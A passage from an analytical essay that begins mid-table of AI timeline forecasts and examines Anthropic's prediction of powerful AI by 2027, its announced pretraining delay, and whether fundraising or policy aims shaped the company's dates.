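|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | Automated AI research | March 2028 |
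| Greenblatt | November 2025 | Powerful AI | 6% by early 2027 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI able to do all AI research | Just under 30% by end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
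| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |

The figure for Sentinel, a forecasting group, comes from *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026). "Superhuman AI" is a looser milestone than the others, so the three-year change in Sentinel's date is more informative than the date itself.

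These forecasts are too unstable to show whether Anthropic will miss its window by a few months. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later he and all his co-authors thought 2027 was likely. If one assessment of one company can move a forecast by a year or more, another could move it back.

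Larger panels have sometimes predicted slower progress than occurred. LEAP's median expert, for example, gave only a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Anthropic's optimism looked more extreme in 2025 than it does now, even though its own forecast date has not been met.

### What a deliberate slowdown would change

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

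The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and other companies are free to carry on.

A six-week delay could matter more for Anthropic's forecast, which has a deadline at the end of June. If pretraining begins in January and takes 100 days, it will end between mid-April and mid-May, leaving only about two months for the remaining training. If this model is the first to meet the definition, the delay might make it miss the deadline. The pause on releases has no such effect, because an unreleased system would still count.

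So far there is little sign that research is slowing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. If an industry-wide slowdown gained the year or two that Amodei wanted in September, a system otherwise due in mid-2027 would arrive in 2028 or 2029.

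Anthropic's forecast would still be wrong in that case, because the company did not make it conditional on there being no slowdown. But the miss would be weaker evidence about how fast AI could have advanced. Lifland and colleagues avoid this problem by making their forecast conditional on no substantial slowdown.

### Do the dates serve fundraising?

A company that needs many billions of dollars has a financial incentive to say that a country of geniuses is two years away. Some of the record is consistent with that incentive having influenced Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic changed Amodei's "could" to "expect", gave no probability, and published no interim predictions that might have been proved wrong sooner. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so early, so the official date may not have reflected its researchers' views.

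Anthropic's projections to investors fit the fundraising explanation less well. The Information reported in late 2025 that the company projected revenue of $70 billion for 2028, which is modest for a company that expected to have powerful AI by then. By May 2026, according to Wiblin, its revenue was already running at $47 billion a year. Anthropic therefore seems to have underestimated its revenue while being too optimistic about powerful AI, whereas a sales pitch would require optimism about revenue. Fundraising could still be a motive, because companies often give investors targets they expect to beat and save their bolder claims for essays and interviews.

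A desire to influence policy better explains the firmest date. Anthropic gave it while asking the US government for tests of AI models, stricter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027. A near date made these requests more urgent, and some of them would have helped Anthropic's business. The company has kept pressing for regulation, including rules that would restrict its own models, and its training delay may reduce its lead.

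Amodei also seems to believe what he says. He said at the CFR event that if progress stopped, people would spend the next ten years laughing at him. By 2020, he and his future co-founders had bet on scaling, which was far less popular with investors then, and they were largely right. On the one interim prediction whose deadline has clearly passed, he was right about the direction of progress but about a year too early, even for his own company.
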